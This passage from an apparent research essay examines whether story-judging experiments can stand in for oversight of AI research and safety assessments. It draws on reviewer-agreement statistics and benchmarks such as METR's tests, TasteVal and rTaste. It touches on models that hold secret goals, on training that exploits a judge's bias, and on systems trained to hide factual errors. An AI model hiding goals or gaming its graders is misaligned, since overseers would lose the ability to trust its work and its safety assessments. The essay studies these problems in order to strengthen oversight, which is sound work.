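Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a mistaken assumption that makes a reassuring result 80% likely whether or not there is a secret goal. With the same ten results, the chance of a secret goal is then about 9%, some 90 times higher than before.

Existing ways of splitting up a judgment do not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. They propose having an AI agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies kept. Reviewers would have less to read, and there would be fewer hidden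 connections for them to miss.

Most experiments on stories leave this problem out, but an experimenter could add it by giving readers ten critics' reports on a novel they have not read, seven of them written by copies of one model known to favor ornate prose. If readers treat those seven reports as independent opinions, they will probably make the same mistake with research.

### Reviewers of research also disagree

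Reviewers of research manuscripts agree little with one another, though they might be expected to agree more than literary judges do because research has facts behind it. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewer agreement. The mean kappa was .17 and the mean intraclass correlation was .34.

If .34 is the reliability of one reviewer, a journal reviewer is about as reliable as one of the poets who rated science-fiction haiku (.33), and less reliable than one of the published writers who rated students' stories (.55). By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of about .61, and a journal would need about 18 reviewers to reach .90.

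These figures show that low agreement is not limited to art, so experimenters can use stories to practise handling noisy panels. They do not show that science is more subjective than fiction. Authors seldom submit work they think is hopeless, and the resulting narrow range of quality can lower agreement. An editor may also deliberately choose one reviewer who knows the statistics and another who knows the theory, in which case their disagreement may be informative.

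### The same methods on stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tried their training methods on research as well as fiction. They collected about 360 project proposals from two training programmes for AI safety researchers and, for each proposal, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A second copy of Haiku graded the plans, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert.

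The second copy's unimproved grades recovered 39% of the gap for plans, against 8% in the story experiment, but the two experiments used different models and the gaps differed in size. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 18 points for plans and 39 for stories, so training on the weak grader's grades raised them by about 7 and 3 points. Comparing the tasks would require using the same models for both.

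Comparing the methods within each setting is more informative. Rubrics improved on the weak grader for stories, but for research plans they recovered about 35% of the gap, no better than the 39% recovered without them. Using the expert's feedback to improve the writing model's instructions, with no training, recovered 25% of the gap for plans and none for stories. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full criticism closed the gap in both settings, and for plans it used a tenth of the expert samples that direct training needed.

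Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, while the fine-tuning result carried over from stories to plans. This evidence is limited because the scores are Opus 4.5's ratings of the plans, and nobody carried out the experiments to see whether they worked.

Rubrics failed on research plans, but experienced researchers may still share a standard that they cannot easily write down. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* similarly found that people often agree about criteria that models cannot convey to one another.

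### Measuring judgment in research directly

Researchers have begun to test models' research judgment directly, so there is less need to infer it from their fiction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on tasks relevant to AI research for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов* (2026), a Russian report on the study by SecurityLab, METR often could not find experts who could beat the best models at programming and optimisation. The models did less well on work that called for judgment.

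In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them informative enough to include in the study. The models kept proposing tests that a program could score, even when METR asked for something else. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

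METR also had models grade these designs. SecurityLab reports that a model's grades matched the researchers' fairly well when the designer was a weaker model, but were too high when the designer was at least as strong as the grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 graded some of GPT-6 Astra's designs an average of 0.2 higher than a human expert did. The AI judges that overrated AI prose made a similar error. Overrating every work by the same amount does little harm in training, but it could be dangerous when a reviewer has to decide whether a safety assessment is good enough to act on. Creative experiments rarely test this kind of verdict, because they mostly have judges choose the better of two works.

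Another METR test had models rate criticisms of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts with five minutes per item, but none matched experts with 15 minutes. If METR had given its experts only five minutes, it would have concluded that the best models were at least as good as experts. Editors who skim stories could mislead an experimenter in the same way. Anyone who wants to repeat a story experiment with arguments could consider Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) used to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

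### Scoring judgment by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored research judgment by the results of experiments. It gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem set the baseline.

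The main measure was:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the best human. This is strong evidence that a model can exceed experts at designing experiments when it can measure its progress. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, reliable scores and did not test whether models can pick a problem worth solving.

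They also hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion, but with so few problems neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who also had to guess what counted as success. The models were also weaker at checking whether an improvement was real, which resembles a reviewer's task. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

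Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing and rank them before anyone knew the results. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. Including the low-ranked ones was useful because researchers seldom pursue ideas they reject, so they rarely learn whether a rejected idea was better. Three AI auditors judged the outcomes. The models' top-ranked choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. As with story length, a crude rule can match much of what looks like judgment. Human researchers might have valued different experiments than the AI auditors did.

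METR and the *TASTE* study of safety proposals compared models with expert opinion, while Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with actual results. An experimenter could combine the two approaches by having experts rank proposed experiments, running all of them, and checking whether the experts' favourites did best. This would test the experts as well as the models, which isn't possible with literary judges because a story has no experimental result to check them against.

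### When nobody can check

Experiments on creative work depend on experts who can check it, so they cannot reproduce the case where nobody can. Expert disagreement and past mistakes provide some indirect evidence about that case.

If a question has one right answer and two experts give opposite answers, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half their disagreement rate:

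average error ≥ disagreement / 2

The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on 77% of the pairs with clearly different scores and disagreed on 23%. If one proposal in each pair was better, then one of the two verdicts was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts were wrong. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because experts who always agree could be wrong every time. If two readers of a story disagree only because their tastes differ, neither has to be wrong, so the disagreement rate doesn't set a lower limit either.

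A supervisor can still use disagreement among experts as a sign of where to be cautious. An experimenter can use stories to test whether a method leaves judges unsure when experts are split, or makes them confident anyway. But disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that every expert shares.

Past scientific mistakes are more useful for studying errors that judges share. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity with forcing physicists to give up the aether. A researcher could show judges only the evidence available in 1880 and see whether an oversight method makes them less confident that the aether exists. But most people and all large language models already know that physicists abandoned the idea, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using recent research that finished after a model's training data ends. Using older,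 weaker models, whose training data ends earlier, would make more finished projects available.

Literary reputations are less useful here. Later critics reversed Hume's ranking of Addison far above Bunyan, but no experiment proved him wrong. They may have learned to see merits in Bunyan that he missed, or taste may have changed. The reversal shows that a confident consensus can break down, but not which consensus was right.

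Even scientific reversals are a biased sample, because they include only the errors that someone found. Errors no one has found are probably harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing corrects mistakes well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. We therefore can't use the number of known reversals to estimate how many of today's accepted findings are wrong.

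Forecasts offer another partial check, because a supervisor can score them later. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow. A supervisor could learn from such a record which judges to trust on similar experiments. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns only what those tests measure. If the tests do not measure honesty well, the model could forecast every result correctly and still be unable to tell whether a system is honest.

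### What a creative-task result allows someone to claim

Failures on creative tasks often carry over to other unverifiable work better than successes do. If training on stories leads a model to exploit its judge, training on research could do the same, because it also repeatedly trains a model against an imperfect judge. A success on stories may depend on something that research lacks, such as experts who can read the whole work in ten minutes. Failures of debate are an exception, since debate may need a fact to argue about and so could fail on stories but still work on research.

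| Result on creative work | Claim it supports | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with one another | The panel provides a stable target | The experts are right |
| Help brings general readers closer to experts | The method can convey this panel's standard on works like these | The method helps people find false claims in research |
| Readers resist a critic who defends the worse story | Readers can partly tell good arguments about stories from bad ones | Readers could resist a system trained to hide factual errors |
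| An AI judge picks the better story as often as an expert does | The judge can rank similar stories | The judge can decide whether research is good enough to act on |
| Training exploits the judge's bias | Experimenters should look for the same failure in research | The failure will be equally large in research |
| Debate does not help readers choose between stories | Debate may be a poor way to convey taste | Debate will fail where evidence can settle the question |
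| A method works on both stories and research plans | The method does not depend on something peculiar to fiction | The method will work where no expert can check the result |
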